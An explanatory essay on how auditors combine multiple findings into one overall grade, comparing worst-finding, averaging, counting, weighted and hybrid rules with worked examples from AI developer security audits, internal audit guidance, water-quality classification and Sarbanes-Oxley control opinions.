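# Combining audit findings into one overall grade: worst finding, average or count

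## What an overall audit grade is and the rules that produce it

In an audit, an independent examiner compares how an organisation works with criteria for how it should work. Auditors examine company accounts, restaurant kitchens, nuclear plants and, more recently, the companies that build advanced AI models. Most audits find several shortfalls of different kinds and sizes, but readers of the report usually want one overall result, such as a yes or no, a letter or a number. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the shortfalls into that result.

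Two auditors can agree on every shortfall and still give different grades. Suppose an audit covers ten areas, nine in excellent order and one with a serious shortfall. An auditor who averages the ten areas will report a good result, while one who grades by the worst finding will report a bad one. The two disagree about whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and often nobody tells the reader which view the grade is based on.

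### From a criterion to a conclusion

In an invented case, a frontier AI developer (a company whose AI models are at or near the most capable) keeps the weights of its newest model on internal servers. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) classes weight protection, access controls and logging as "system-level" controls. It presents realism as the main advantage of auditing such controls, since the auditor learns whether they work in live operation.

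The auditor starts from a criterion, which here is the company's policy that only named staff may read the weights and that the company withdraws access within a day when someone changes team. The auditor then compares the accounts that can read the weights with the staff register on a chosen date. The evidence is a list of 60 accounts, four of which belong to people who moved to other teams more than a month earlier. The auditor records this as a finding, which is a specific shortfall against a stated criterion.

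The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asks its auditors to develop four elements of a finding where the audit needs them. These are listed in GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the US government auditing standards: criteria, condition, cause and effect. In the example, the condition is the four live accounts. The cause might be that the personnel system does not notify the access system when someone transfers. The effect is that four people who don't need the weights could copy them. The cause is worth recording even when the effect looks small, because two findings with the same cause may be one problem.

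Next the auditor assigns the finding a severity, which reflects how much harm it could allow and how likely that harm is. Some organisations use a grid, such as the one in the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*. Auditors look up likelihood (not likely or likely) against impact (low, medium or high) and read off one of five labels, from "No Issue" to "Material". Theft of the weights would surely count as high impact. If the auditor thinks theft unlikely, because the system logs every read and the four people still work there, the rating is "Moderate". If nobody logs the reads and the auditor therefore thinks theft likely, the same four accounts are rated "Material", two levels higher.

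The main professional guidance on this comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association for people who audit organisations from within. Its December 2025 practice guide, *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, also bases significance on likelihood and impact, judged against the organisation's own objectives and appetite for risk. That suits a board but is too narrow for an audit that outsiders rely on, since much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who never agreed to the company's appetite for risk. Severity in such an audit has to include harm to them.

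The last step is the overall conclusion, which draws only on open findings. A finding is open if nobody has verified its correction by the date to which the grade applies. If the grade applies to 30 June, the company deletes the four accounts on 28 June, and the auditor retests on 9 July, the finding was still open on 30 June, even if the company had sincerely said the problem was fixed. The rule specifies a date because the company and the auditor could otherwise both be right about whether a finding is open, and it requires a verifier so that the company doesn't close its own findings. GAO accordingly has auditors evaluate whether the organisation took appropriate corrective action on earlier findings that could bear significantly on the current audit. An older IIA rating tool, with grades from A to D, gives the lowest grade to units that failed to follow up major deficiencies from a previous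 report.

The date matters more than usual for AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with explicit conditions for its validity, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

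### The rules

In the formulas below, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the severities of the $n$ open findings, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are scores for $k$ tests or areas, and $G$ is the overall result.

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-finding rule | $G = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ | The overall grade equals the grade of the most severe open finding. |
| Averaging | $G = (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)/(w_1 + \dots + w_k)$ | The grade is the mean score, with equal or unequal weights $w$. |
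| Counting | $G = n$, or $G = c/C$ | The grade depends on the number of open findings, or on how many of $C$ criteria the company meets ($c$). |
| Weighted sum | $G = p(s_1) + \dots + p(s_n)$ | Each finding carries points $p$ according to its severity or importance, and the auditor adds them up. |
| Hybrid rule | $G = \min(A,\ L(s_{\max}))$ | $A$ is a grade from a sum, average or count; $L$ is the best grade that the worst open finding allows. Higher is better here. |

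The rules differ most in how much they allow compensation, where good results in one area offset bad results in another. Averaging allows it openly, as does counting the criteria met, since any criterion met can make up for any criterion failed. A weighted sum allows it less visibly, because a company with one grave finding and a clean record elsewhere can stay under the same points limit as a company with several trivial findings. The worst-finding rule allows no compensation, and a hybrid rule allows it up to the limit that the worst finding sets.

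Compensation is different from a compensating control, which is a second safeguard against the same harm. If the company's network blocks any large outbound transfer, the four stale accounts are less dangerous, and the auditor can fairly lower the severity of that finding. An excellent whistleblowing policy does nothing to stop someone copying the weights, but it would still raise the overall grade if that grade were an average.

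The worst-finding rule also has a weakness: once one finding has set the grade, further findings at or below that severity don't change it, however many there are. Escalation partly addresses this by letting the auditor treat several lesser findings as one finding of higher severity because of their joint effect. Suppose the audit of the weights yields three moderate findings: the stale accounts, a gap in the read logs, and no alarm on large transfers. Together they would let someone take the model without leaving a trace, so an auditor could reasonably record them as a single high finding. Three spelling mistakes in three policies wouldn't justify escalation, because they don't combine into a more serious problem. An auditor who escalates therefore needs to write down how the findings combine.

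Counting has a different weakness because it depends on what the auditor chooses to write down. The IIA lets auditors communicate low-risk issues informally instead of reporting them as findings, if their methodology allows it. An auditor can also split one problem into three findings or merge three into one. These choices change the count without changing how safe the company is. Leaving out low-risk issues doesn't change a grade based on the worst finding, but merging findings can if the merged finding receives a higher severity.

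### Severity levels are ordered categories

Labels such as low, moderate, high and critical rank findings by severity but don't show how far apart the levels are. In security work, the step from high to critical is probably far larger than the step from low to moderate. A low finding may take an afternoon to tidy up, while a critical one could let a thief steal the model, which can't be undone.

Averaging requires distances between the severity labels. To take a mean, someone has to replace the labels with numbers, and the usual 1, 2, 3, 4 makes all the steps equal. Suppose company A has one low and one critical finding, and company B has two high findings. With codes of 1 to 4, A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B looks worse. If critical is coded as 10 and the other three codes stay the same, A averages 5.5 and B still averages 3, so A looks worse. Both codings preserve the order of the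 labels and use the same audit evidence, so which company looks worse depends on a choice of numbers that no auditor observed.

The worst-finding rule favours B under both codings because it uses only the order of the levels, and A's worst finding is critical while B's is high. A count of findings at or above a given level is also unaffected by the coding, but it can favour the other company. Here, A has one finding at high or above and B has two. Weighted sums do depend on the numbers, but the numbers are visible. If a scheme gives one point for a low finding and ten for a critical one, people can see that it treats ten low findings as equal to one critical finding, and they can dispute that. People tend not to dispute the equal steps in an average of labels because they don't notice that they have chosen them.

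These objections don't apply to averaging real measurements. If an auditor runs the same attack against several systems and records the share of attempts each one blocks, the mean of those shares is valid. Whether a strong system should make up for a weak one is a separate question.

The worst-finding rule needs only the order of severities, but it compares them across areas, so "high" in the security review has to mean roughly the same as "high" in the governance review. Otherwise the wrong finding will set the grade. The IIA tells audit departments to define the labels clearly, document them and train staff on them, so that similar findings receive similar ratings. It treats three levels as the basic scale and warns that ten levels invite needless debate, while just high and low may oversimplify.

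### How the Institute of Internal Auditors tells auditors to conclude

The IIA's standards require every assurance engagement (an audit that ends in an assessment rather than just advice) to produce a conclusion on how effective the organisation's governance, risk management and controls are. The conclusion must summarise the auditors' professional judgement about the overall significance of the findings. The standards don't require a rating scale, but the practice guide offers one with three tiers: satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory.

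To choose a tier, auditors weigh the number, significance and pervasiveness of the findings, along with compensating controls and areas where they found nothing wrong. The IIA adds that a single high finding, such as a major security vulnerability, may outweigh many low ones, and that one significant issue may show that a whole process is ineffective even if other controls look sound. The head of internal audit should set the threshold for "unsatisfactory" in advance and tell the board and senior management. The suggested example of a threshold is one or more high findings, or several medium ones together, which combines the worst-finding rule with something close to escalation.

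The guide's worked examples give milder grades than that threshold would. In one, an audit of how a company manages changes to its IT systems yields one high finding (inadequate testing, which had caused incidents) and two low ones about documentation. The sample conclusion is "needs improvement" because a basic framework exists, whereas the sample threshold would make the audit "unsatisfactory". For one high and two medium findings, the IIA expects "unsatisfactory" or, at best, "needs improvement", depending on context.

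So a high finding rules out the top grade, and judgement decides between the two below it. This is a hybrid rule that allows a little compensation, since the IT department's sound framework kept it out of the bottom grade. The rule is sensible enough for a board that knows its auditor and can ask questions. It works less well for outsiders comparing two companies, because two heads of audit could both follow the guidance but set different thresholds and grade identical findings differently. The IIA also encourages auditors to try to agree each finding's significance with management before issuing the report. This helps correct mistakes, but where one high finding settles the grade, management has a strong incentive to argue that the finding is medium.

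The same logic applies when a head of audit draws a conclusion from several audits. *Things to consider when preparing for your annual internal audit opinion*, from the Chartered IIA, the IIA's British counterpart, calls a single audit "micro-assurance" and an overall opinion covering a defined period "macro-assurance". In one of the IIA's examples, five audits each found weak control over user access, and the head of audit rated the whole enterprise "needs improvement" because of that pattern. Averaging the five audits' grades could easily have hidden the pattern, since the audits were otherwise decent.

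### Opinion, grade, ranking and assurance level

People use "the audit result" for four different things, and each serves a different decision.

A pass or fail opinion is for decisions between two actions, such as whether a customer should sign, a regulator should grant a licence or a company should release a model. It needs one threshold and doesn't show how far above or below it the company stands.

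A grade on a scale keeps some of that distance. It helps a board or a supervisor decide how much attention a company needs and how soon, and shows whether the company has improved since last year. The IIA observes that boards often give particular attention to "unsatisfactory" engagements and ask the responsible managers to present action plans.

Buyers choosing between suppliers want a ranking, and so do campaigners who hope to embarrass the company in last place. But a ranking only compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether even the top one meets a reasonable standard. Rankings also need fine distinctions, which may be one reason their publishers like averages, because a worst-finding grade with four levels will leave many companies tied.

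An assurance level is the degree of confidence that the evidence and the auditor's access justify. It is separate from how good the result is, and it helps readers decide how far to rely on the opinion, grade or ranking beside it. The IIA distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance by the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar four-step scale for AI companies, and they want audit reports to state scope, level of assurance and conclusions separately.

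An audit report should state assurance separately from the grade. If the two were combined, a reader who saw a "B" could not tell whether the auditor had looked hard and found moderate faults or had read a few policies and found none. The report should also show coverage, meaning how much of what could go wrong the audit tested, next to the grade. Under the worst-finding rule, another test can lower a company's grade but never raise it, so a company that expects this rule does best to keep the audit narrow unless the report also shows what the auditor left out.

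## One invented audit graded under each rule

An auditor runs the same 20 tests on two invented frontier AI developers and scores each by severity: 0 for no finding, 1 for low, 2 for moderate, 3 for high and 4 for critical. Developer A passes 19 tests and has one critical finding: a contractor's account can copy the weights of A's newest model, nobody logs what the account reads, and no alarm sounds when a large file leaves the network. Developer B has moderate findings on eight other tests and passes the remaining 12. Some of its incident reports went out late, its register of outside testers is out of date, several staff missed their security training, and the other five findings are similar. None of the eight would let anyone take a model, and the auditor has checked that they don't combine into something worse.

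| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 4/20 = 0.2 | 16/20 = 0.8 | B |
| Number of findings | 1 | 8 | B |
| Share of tests passed | 95% | 60% | B |
| Worst finding | 4 (critical) | 2 (moderate) | A |

A customer who mainly fears theft of the model should prefer B, but would choose A if going by the average, the count or the pass rate. A has the better average because a single test can add at most 4/20, or 0.2, to it. A would need five critical findings before its average was worse than B's.

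Statisticians have the same problem when they combine many measures of a country into one score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives the example of two countries with four indicators each, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, both average 6, although social conditions in the two would be very different.

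### Three ways to change the result without changing the companies

The easiest way to lower a mean score is to add tests that everyone passes. If the auditor adds 20 of them to each audit, the means halve to 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. If the pass mark were a mean of 0.5, B would go from failing to passing. The number of findings and the worst finding stay the same. If the auditor adds tests only to B's audit, B needs 61 extra passes to get its mean below A's original 0.2. An automated check of whether each policy document has an owner and a review date could supply them in an afternoon.

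Duplicate tests have a similar effect. If five of the 20 tests examine the same login system, that system makes up a quarter of the average, although nobody chose that weight. The OECD calls this double counting and warns against relying on statistics alone to find it. In one index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but someone still had to judge whether the two shares measured the same thing.

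The count depends on how auditors split or merge findings. A's critical finding involves an account, a missing log and a missing alarm, so one auditor could record it as three findings. B's eight findings might have only two causes, such as an understaffed compliance team and an old training system, so another auditor could record two. Both choices are defensible, but together they change the count to 3 for A and 2 for B, which makes B look better.

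Splitting a grave problem into several findings can also improve a company's grade under the worst-finding rule. Suppose the auditor records A's problem as three findings and rates each one moderate, because each looks tolerable alone. A's worst finding then drops from critical to moderate, the same as B's, and A still beats B on the average and the count. Escalation would restore the critical rating, but only if the auditor notices that the three findings belong together.

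Weights can also reverse the order. With 2 points for a moderate finding and 8 for a critical one, B has 16 points and A has 8, so B is worse. With 3 and 27, A has 27 and B has 24, so A is worse. A is worse whenever a critical finding is weighted more than eight times as heavily as a moderate one. So the scheme's designer decides which developer gets the better grade by choosing a ratio of 4 or 9, neither of which looks absurd.

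The OECD points out that a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange, which sets how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another. People usually read it as a statement of importance instead. But even if security is called "the most important area" and has a weight of 30%, a company can still offset a disaster there with good results in the other 70%.

The choice of weights can change real rankings considerably. The handbook ranks 23 countries on technology, using the same eight indicators and five ways of setting the weights. Finland comes first every time. South Korea is fifth with equal weights but second when experts compare the indicators in pairs. Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Its best place comes from a method called "benefit of the doubt", which gives each country the weights most favorable to it. The same method puts Finland, Sweden and the United States in a three-way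 tie for first. An audited company that negotiates its own weights would be seeking a similar advantage.

The OECD asks designers of composite scores to be open about their choices and to recalculate the results under plausible alternatives, rather than give up on such scores. For A and B, that would mean reporting the tipping ratio of eight alongside the totals, so that readers can decide whether they would set the ratio higher or lower.

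### Rules between the average and the maximum

Averaging and the worst-finding rule both belong to a family of formulas called power means, which also supplies a range of rules between the two. For severities $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with a zero for each test that the company passes, the power mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Raising $p$ makes large severities count for more, because raising 4 to a power increases it much faster than raising 2 to the same power. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the maximum. To see why, divide every severity by the largest one, $m$, which gives

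$$M_p = m\left(\frac{(s_1/m)^p + \dots + (s_n/m)^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The fraction in brackets lies between $1/n$ and 1, because the worst finding contributes 1 to the numerator and no other finding contributes more. As $p$ grows, the fraction's $p$-th root approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches $m$.

The two developers tie when their sums of powers are equal. A has one 4 and B has eight 2s, so

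$$4^p = 8 \times 2^p \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2^p = 8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 3.$$

| $p$ | Developer A | Developer B | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.26 | B |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.47 | Tie |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.59 | A |
| 10 | 2.96 | 1.82 | A |
| No limit (maximum) | 4.00 | 2.00 | A |

This is the weighting problem in another form. With the number of tests fixed, ranking by a power mean gives the same order as adding up $s^p$ points for each finding. At $p = 3$, a moderate finding adds 8 points and a critical one adds 64, which is the tipping ratio of eight. But a higher $p$ makes padding less effective. Adding 20 easy tests halves the ordinary average but lowers the power mean at $p = 3$ by only about a fifth.

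The power mean also treats ordered categories as numbers, so the tie at an exponent of 3 is less meaningful than it looks. If the auditor codes critical as 5 instead of 4, the developers tie at an exponent of about 2.3. If critical is coded as 10, they tie at about 1.3.

For scores where higher is better, the OECD suggests the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores, as a compromise. The country with 21, 1, 1 and 1 then gets 2.14, and the one with four 6s still gets 6. Improving a low score also has a larger effect than improving a high one. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its result by 19%, while adding a point to any of the second country's scores increases its result by only 4%.

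The geometric mean doesn't work on raw severities, because a clean test has severity zero and makes the whole product zero. Using a quality score of 5 minus the severity avoids this, but A then gets 4.61 and B gets 4.08, so A still looks better. One very bad result among 20 has too little weight for this compromise to make much difference.

Another family of rules sorts the results from worst to best and weights each by its position in the list, whichever test it came from. Yager (1988) proposed this in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*. Putting all the weight on the worst result gives the worst-finding rule, and equal weights give the average. Yager describes the method as lying between requiring every criterion to be satisfied and requiring only one.

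One version averages only the worst few results. A's worst two are 4 and 0 and B's are 2 and 2, so the developers tie with an average of 2. With the worst three, B looks worse. If the auditor fixes how many results to include, adding easy tests can't dilute this average as it would an ordinary mean. The auditor still has to assign numbers to the severity levels.

Letting the tests vote can still hide a critical finding, even though it avoids both numerical scores and compensation in the technical sense. The OECD handbook describes a voting method, dating back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, that compares each pair of countries by counting how many indicators favour each one. The handbook classes it as non-compensatory because it counts which side has the advantage on each indicator and ignores the size of that advantage. Here, A beats B on eight tests and loses on one, so A easily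 wins the vote despite its critical finding. A hybrid rule would prevent that.

A common way to rank is to give points for each finishing position and add them up, but removing one competitor can then reorder the others. In one of the handbook's examples, four countries ranked on seven indicators total 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Without the last country, the other three total 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order. If developers were ranked this way, a weak company could change the winner by withdrawing. The worst-finding rule avoids this problem because a company's grade depends only on its own findings. The OECD cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no perfect aggregation rule exists, so choosing a rule means deciding which faults are tolerable for the purpose.

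### The penalty for a thorough audit

The worst-finding rule penalises developers who allow more testing. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of producing a high finding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one high finding in $n$ tests is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 tests and 87% for 40. Two equally careful developers could therefore expect quite different grades if one allowed four times as much testing. A count has the same fault, since the expected number of high findings rises from 0.5 to 2. The expected average doesn't change, which is an advantage of averaging.

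How bad this is depends on whether the findings behind the 5% are real. If they are, the developer with 40 tests has the right grade and the other developer has been lucky, and reporting coverage next to the grade fixes much of the problem. If some are false alarms, more testing produces more undeserved bad grades, and the reader can learn from the coverage only that this may have happened.

Water regulators have long faced this problem, because European law requires them to classify lakes and rivers from several kinds of evidence, such as algae, plants and fish. Official guidance recommends a "one-out, all-out" rule, under which the kind of evidence with the worst result sets the class. *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification* (Ellis, 2007), a report for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, considers a site exactly on the boundary of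 acceptable quality, where each measure has a 5% chance of failing the site by accident. If the measures are independent, the chance of a false failure is 5.0% with one measure, 9.8% with two, 14.3% with three, 18.5% with four and 22.6% with five.

Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises. To keep the overall risk at 5%, five tests each need about 99% confidence instead of 95%, and 40 tests would each need 99.87%. Ellis reports that Tony Warn, a policy manager at the agency, asked what would stop someone from adding lots of clean measures to weaken the test applied to the one bad measure. Dilution is therefore possible under a worst-finding rule too. A developer with a real weakness could ask for dozens of easy tests and then argue that the evidence of that weakness no longer meets the higher standard.

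Ellis sees considerable merit in a simpler approach, in which the regulator picks two or three measures carefully, requires 95% confidence on each, and accepts a 10 or 15% risk of wrongly failing sites exactly on the boundary, which are probably rare. The agency's meeting also agreed to fix the rule before seeing the data. Its members called this "Cake's Law", after the saying about having your cake and eating it. *How bad is bad water?*, from the Polish water-sector site Wodne Sprawy, mentions a related proposal to classify the chemical condition of water only where the full required set of measurements exists. This would leave more rivers unclassified but make the classified ones easier to compare.

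In audits of AI developers, I would apply the statistical correction only to tests with random error, such as repeated attempts to get a model to give dangerous help. A contractor's live account in the access list is not a sampling error, so checking 39 other things doesn't make that finding more doubtful.

Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, classified ten Polish lakes from five groups of organisms. They simulated 10,000 new samples for each group in each lake to see how often random error changed the lake's class. Averaging put nine of the ten lakes in a better status class than the worst-element rule did. The overall error rates of the rules did not differ significantly, but the worst-element rule produced more classes that were too harsh, and averaging produced more that were too lenient. Noisier data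 increased the errors under the worst-element rule but had no significant effect under averaging.

This is useful evidence about stability, but not about which rule is right. Moe and colleagues counted a class as correct if it matched what the same rule gave for the original measurements, so a rule that was consistently too lenient could still score well. They also averaged classes coded as whole numbers, which they call "not ideal". They warn that averaging may fail to protect the most sensitive part of a lake, and that someone could manipulate the weights to get the result they want.

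The worst-finding rule can be less reliable when several tests measure the same weakness. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) used simulated and real monitoring data, and found the worst-element rule acceptable when the elements reflected different pressures and the measurements were not too uncertain. Adding elements was especially problematic when they all addressed the same pressure. Similarly, if an auditor runs ten noisy tests for one weakness and takes the worst result, the main effect is to give random error ten chances to lower the grade. It would be better to combine those ten results into one first, then apply the worst-finding rule across different weaknesses.

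### Separate routes to harm and layers of protection

Whether the worst finding is a good summary also depends on how the findings relate to the harm. Consider five separate ways to steal a model, any one of which would be enough. Four have a 0.001 chance of succeeding in a year and the fifth has a 0.2 chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.203.$$

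The worst route alone gives a risk of 0.2, so the worst-finding rule is almost exactly right here. The average of the five is 0.041, about a fifth of the true risk. Making the four safe routes safer would barely help, so an aggregation rule should not reward the company much for it.

The worst-finding rule works less well when many routes carry similar risk. Eight independent routes with a 0.03 chance each give an overall risk of about 0.22, higher than that of a single route at 0.2. If developer B's eight moderate findings had been eight ways to steal the model, B might have been as dangerous as A, and the auditor should have escalated. Whether or not the routes are independent, the overall risk is at least that of the worst route and at most the sum of the risks from all routes.

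Layers of protection work the other way round. Suppose a thief has to get past an access control, a monitoring system and a block on large transfers, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.2^3 = 0.008.$$

An auditor who rated each layer separately and took the worst would report 0.2, which is 25 times the correct figure. That would be unfair to a company that had deliberately built three imperfect defences instead of relying on one.

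But the layers may not be independent. If they always fail together, the chance of losing the model is 0.2, and the second and third layers add no protection. Even partial dependence can greatly increase the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker gets an administrator's password that switches off all three layers, and that otherwise they fail independently, with each layer's total failure rate still at 20%. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.054, nearly seven times the figure for independent layers. Testing each layer separately would give the same 20% whether or not the layers were independent, so the auditor has to look for shared passwords, shared suppliers and shared staff.

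The same issue arises for methods meant to keep an AI model itself from causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven such techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and argues that the value of combining them depends on how correlated their failures are. If every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using more of them would add no protection.

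However dependent the layers are, the chance that all of them fail can't exceed the failure rate of the strongest. If the transfer block fails only 1% of the time, theft by this route has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, even if the other two layers are useless. This limit doesn't apply to a thief who can avoid the transfer block, such as a contractor who can walk out with a hard drive.

The auditor should therefore first rate the chance that an attacker gets through all the layers on each route, allowing for weaknesses the layers share, and then apply the worst-finding rule across the routes. Real audits rarely have reliable probabilities for this, but an auditor can still draw the routes and mark the defences on each. Developer A's finding stays critical under this method because the account, the log and the alarm were the three layers on one route, and all three had already failed.

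## Company financial controls, where one material weakness decides the opinion

Auditors of American listed companies have used a worst-finding rule since late 2004. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to report each year on their company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep its published accounts reliable. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard set by the auditors' regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An auditor who can complete the work must conclude that the controls were ineffective if there is even one material weakness, and effective otherwise.

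The auditor gives a separate opinion on the accounts. A company with accurate accounts can still receive an adverse opinion on its controls, because that opinion concerns the errors the controls could let through. *Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404* (2010), a handbook for companies, gives the example of a company with no effective control over cash payments. Even if the staff have processed every payment correctly, the missing control is likely to be a material weakness when they handle enough money.

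### From a deficiency to an adverse opinion

The PCAOB defines three levels of severity.

| Level | Meaning | Who hears about it from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or badly operated, so staff doing their normal work can't prevent or catch misstatements in time. | Managers |
| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies that are less severe than a material weakness, "yet important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee financial reporting. | Managers and the board's audit committee |
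| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies that leave "a reasonable possibility" of a material misstatement getting past the controls and into the annual or interim accounts. | Managers, the audit committee and, through the adverse opinion, the public |

A misstatement is material if it would influence someone who relies on the accounts. A "reasonable possibility" is any likelihood that accounting rules class as reasonably possible or probable, which the handbook equates with "more than remote".

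Suppose a manufacturer's auditor treats a misstatement of $5 million as material and discovers that sales clerks can change prices in the billing system without approval. The auditor first judges how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be. Sales of $80 million pass through the system and clerks change hundreds of prices a month, so an error above $5 million is reasonably possible. The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on the likelihood or find a wrong price.

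Next the auditor looks for compensating controls. Under PCAOB standards, one counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose the sales director compares revenue with the budget each month and investigates gaps above $2 million. Errors of $1 million a month would escape this review and reach $12 million by December, so it doesn't compensate for the missing approvals. A weekly comparison of every changed price with the customer's contract probably would compensate for them.

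The auditor then considers deficiencies together. If the manufacturer also has three weak controls over inventory, each of which could let through an error of up to $2 million, none is material alone, but together they could misstate inventory by up to $6 million. The PCAOB requires auditors to check for this combined effect wherever deficiencies affect the same account, the same claim about an account or the same component of internal control. The definition of a material weakness includes this escalation, in which several lesser findings count as one more serious finding.

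Some facts point to a material weakness in themselves. These include fraud of any size by senior managers, the correction of a material error in accounts the company has already published (a restatement), a material error that the auditor caught and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. Companies objected to the last of these when the PCAOB proposed the first version of the standard, because the audit committee hires the auditor. The PCAOB replied in the final text of that version, *Auditing Standard No. 2*, that some conflict is inherent in what society expects of auditors.

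Finally, the auditor decides which weaknesses remain on the last day of the financial year. If the manufacturer introduces price approvals in September and the auditor can test them on enough sales, the earlier weakness no longer counts. If it introduces them on 30 December, the auditor will probably have too little evidence that they work, so the weakness still counts. A repair in January comes too late, and the auditor gives no opinion on what managers write about it. A separate PCAOB standard, AS 6115, covers reports on whether a previously reported weakness still exists.

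### What the rule ignores

The auditor gives an adverse opinion if any open finding is a material weakness after allowing for compensating controls and combinations of deficiencies. Neither excellent payroll controls nor extra clean tests can offset a material weakness in pricing controls. But nine unrelated significant deficiencies leave the opinion clean. The auditor reports these privately, so investors usually won't learn of them from the auditor. Nor can the auditor state publicly that it noticed no lesser deficiencies, because the PCAOB doesn't require auditors to search for them.

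A company has little ability to protect its result by narrowing the audit, because the auditor must obtain evidence on controls over every relevant claim in the significant accounts. If the company restricts this work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

The fixed date makes timing matter a great deal. According to *Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*, adverse conclusions resulted more from finding problems too late to fix them than from the nature of the problems. Faults in the year-end closing of the books and in tax calculations were often found after the year had ended. A company that finds a serious gap in March and repairs it by October can get a clean opinion, although its accounts were exposed for months. A company that finds the same gap the following January gets an adverse opinion. This gives companies a good reason to look early, but investors can't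 conclude from a clean opinion that the controls worked all year.

### Arguments over severity

Because one material weakness decides the opinion, much of the argument is about that label, starting with how to define it. Under the rules before 2004, whether a problem was a "reportable condition", the level below a material weakness, depended only on the auditor's judgement. The PCAOB observed that nobody could question that judgement, so it defined both upper levels, significant deficiency and material weakness, by likelihood and magnitude. Most commenters on the draft objected, mainly because they thought the threshold for a significant deficiency was too low. The PCAOB kept the "more than remote" likelihood threshold, arguing that managers who decide a repair isn't worth the cost usually have a compensating control that covers the risk.

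In 2007 the PCAOB changed the wording to "reasonable possibility". Some critics thought the word "remote" in the old wording had led auditors to identify too many material weaknesses. According to the handbook, the old and new wording mean exactly the same thing in the accounting rules, and one view is that the change was cosmetic.

The handbook also describes research on how companies and auditors applied the definitions, apparently using the data that Bedard and Graham published in 2011. The researchers examined 44 audit engagements at larger listed companies in 2004 and 2005, which gave 76 observations and around 4,000 deficiencies. Auditors found over 70% of the deficiencies, and tests of controls uncovered over 80%. When managers and auditors both rated a deficiency, managers often rated it less severe. This is direct evidence that companies tend to be lenient when they rate their own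 deficiencies, although it assumes that the auditors' ratings were right, and the data come from the first two years of a new regime.

Averaging would reduce the pressure on any one label, but it would also make a material weakness hard to notice. Those 4,000 deficiencies come to about 53 per observation. Suppose an auditor codes the three levels as 1, 2 and 3 and finds 52 ordinary deficiencies and one material weakness. The average is 1.04. If managers persuade the auditor to downgrade the material weakness to a significant deficiency, the average falls to 1.02. They would gain almost nothing from the argument, because almost nobody reading the average would have noticed the material weakness.

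### How many weaknesses go unreported

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, measured under-reporting among companies that had restated their accounts and had control weaknesses at the time of the original errors. They checked what each company had reported about its controls alongside the faulty accounts. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness. The others and their auditors had called the controls effective. The share that reported weaknesses also declined over time, so a fall in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls had improved.

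Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditor more for work other than the audit. They were more likely to report them if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or the managers had recently changed. This fits the view that incentives affect what gets reported, though the researchers didn't observe the conversations in which managers and auditors settled on a rating. The 32.4% doesn't apply to all companies with weak controls, since many never restate their accounts. Weaknesses are also easier to recognise in hindsight.

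The handbook cites a study of 2,451 companies in which the smaller ones reported a greater proportion of the material weaknesses. Smaller companies may well have worse controls, but part of the gap could come from larger companies failing to report weaknesses they had.

Rice, Weber and Wu later examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 admitted to them only when they restated. So 30% of the 448 companies that disclosed a weakness had warned investors in advance. That is close to the earlier figure, although the two samples probably overlap.

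Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, gave more recent data in her speech *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*. Adverse opinions rose from 3.4% of all control opinions in 2010 to 6.0% (231 of 3,874) in 2014. In 2014, 438 of the audited companies restated earlier accounts, and more than 76% of those 438 received a clean opinion on their controls.

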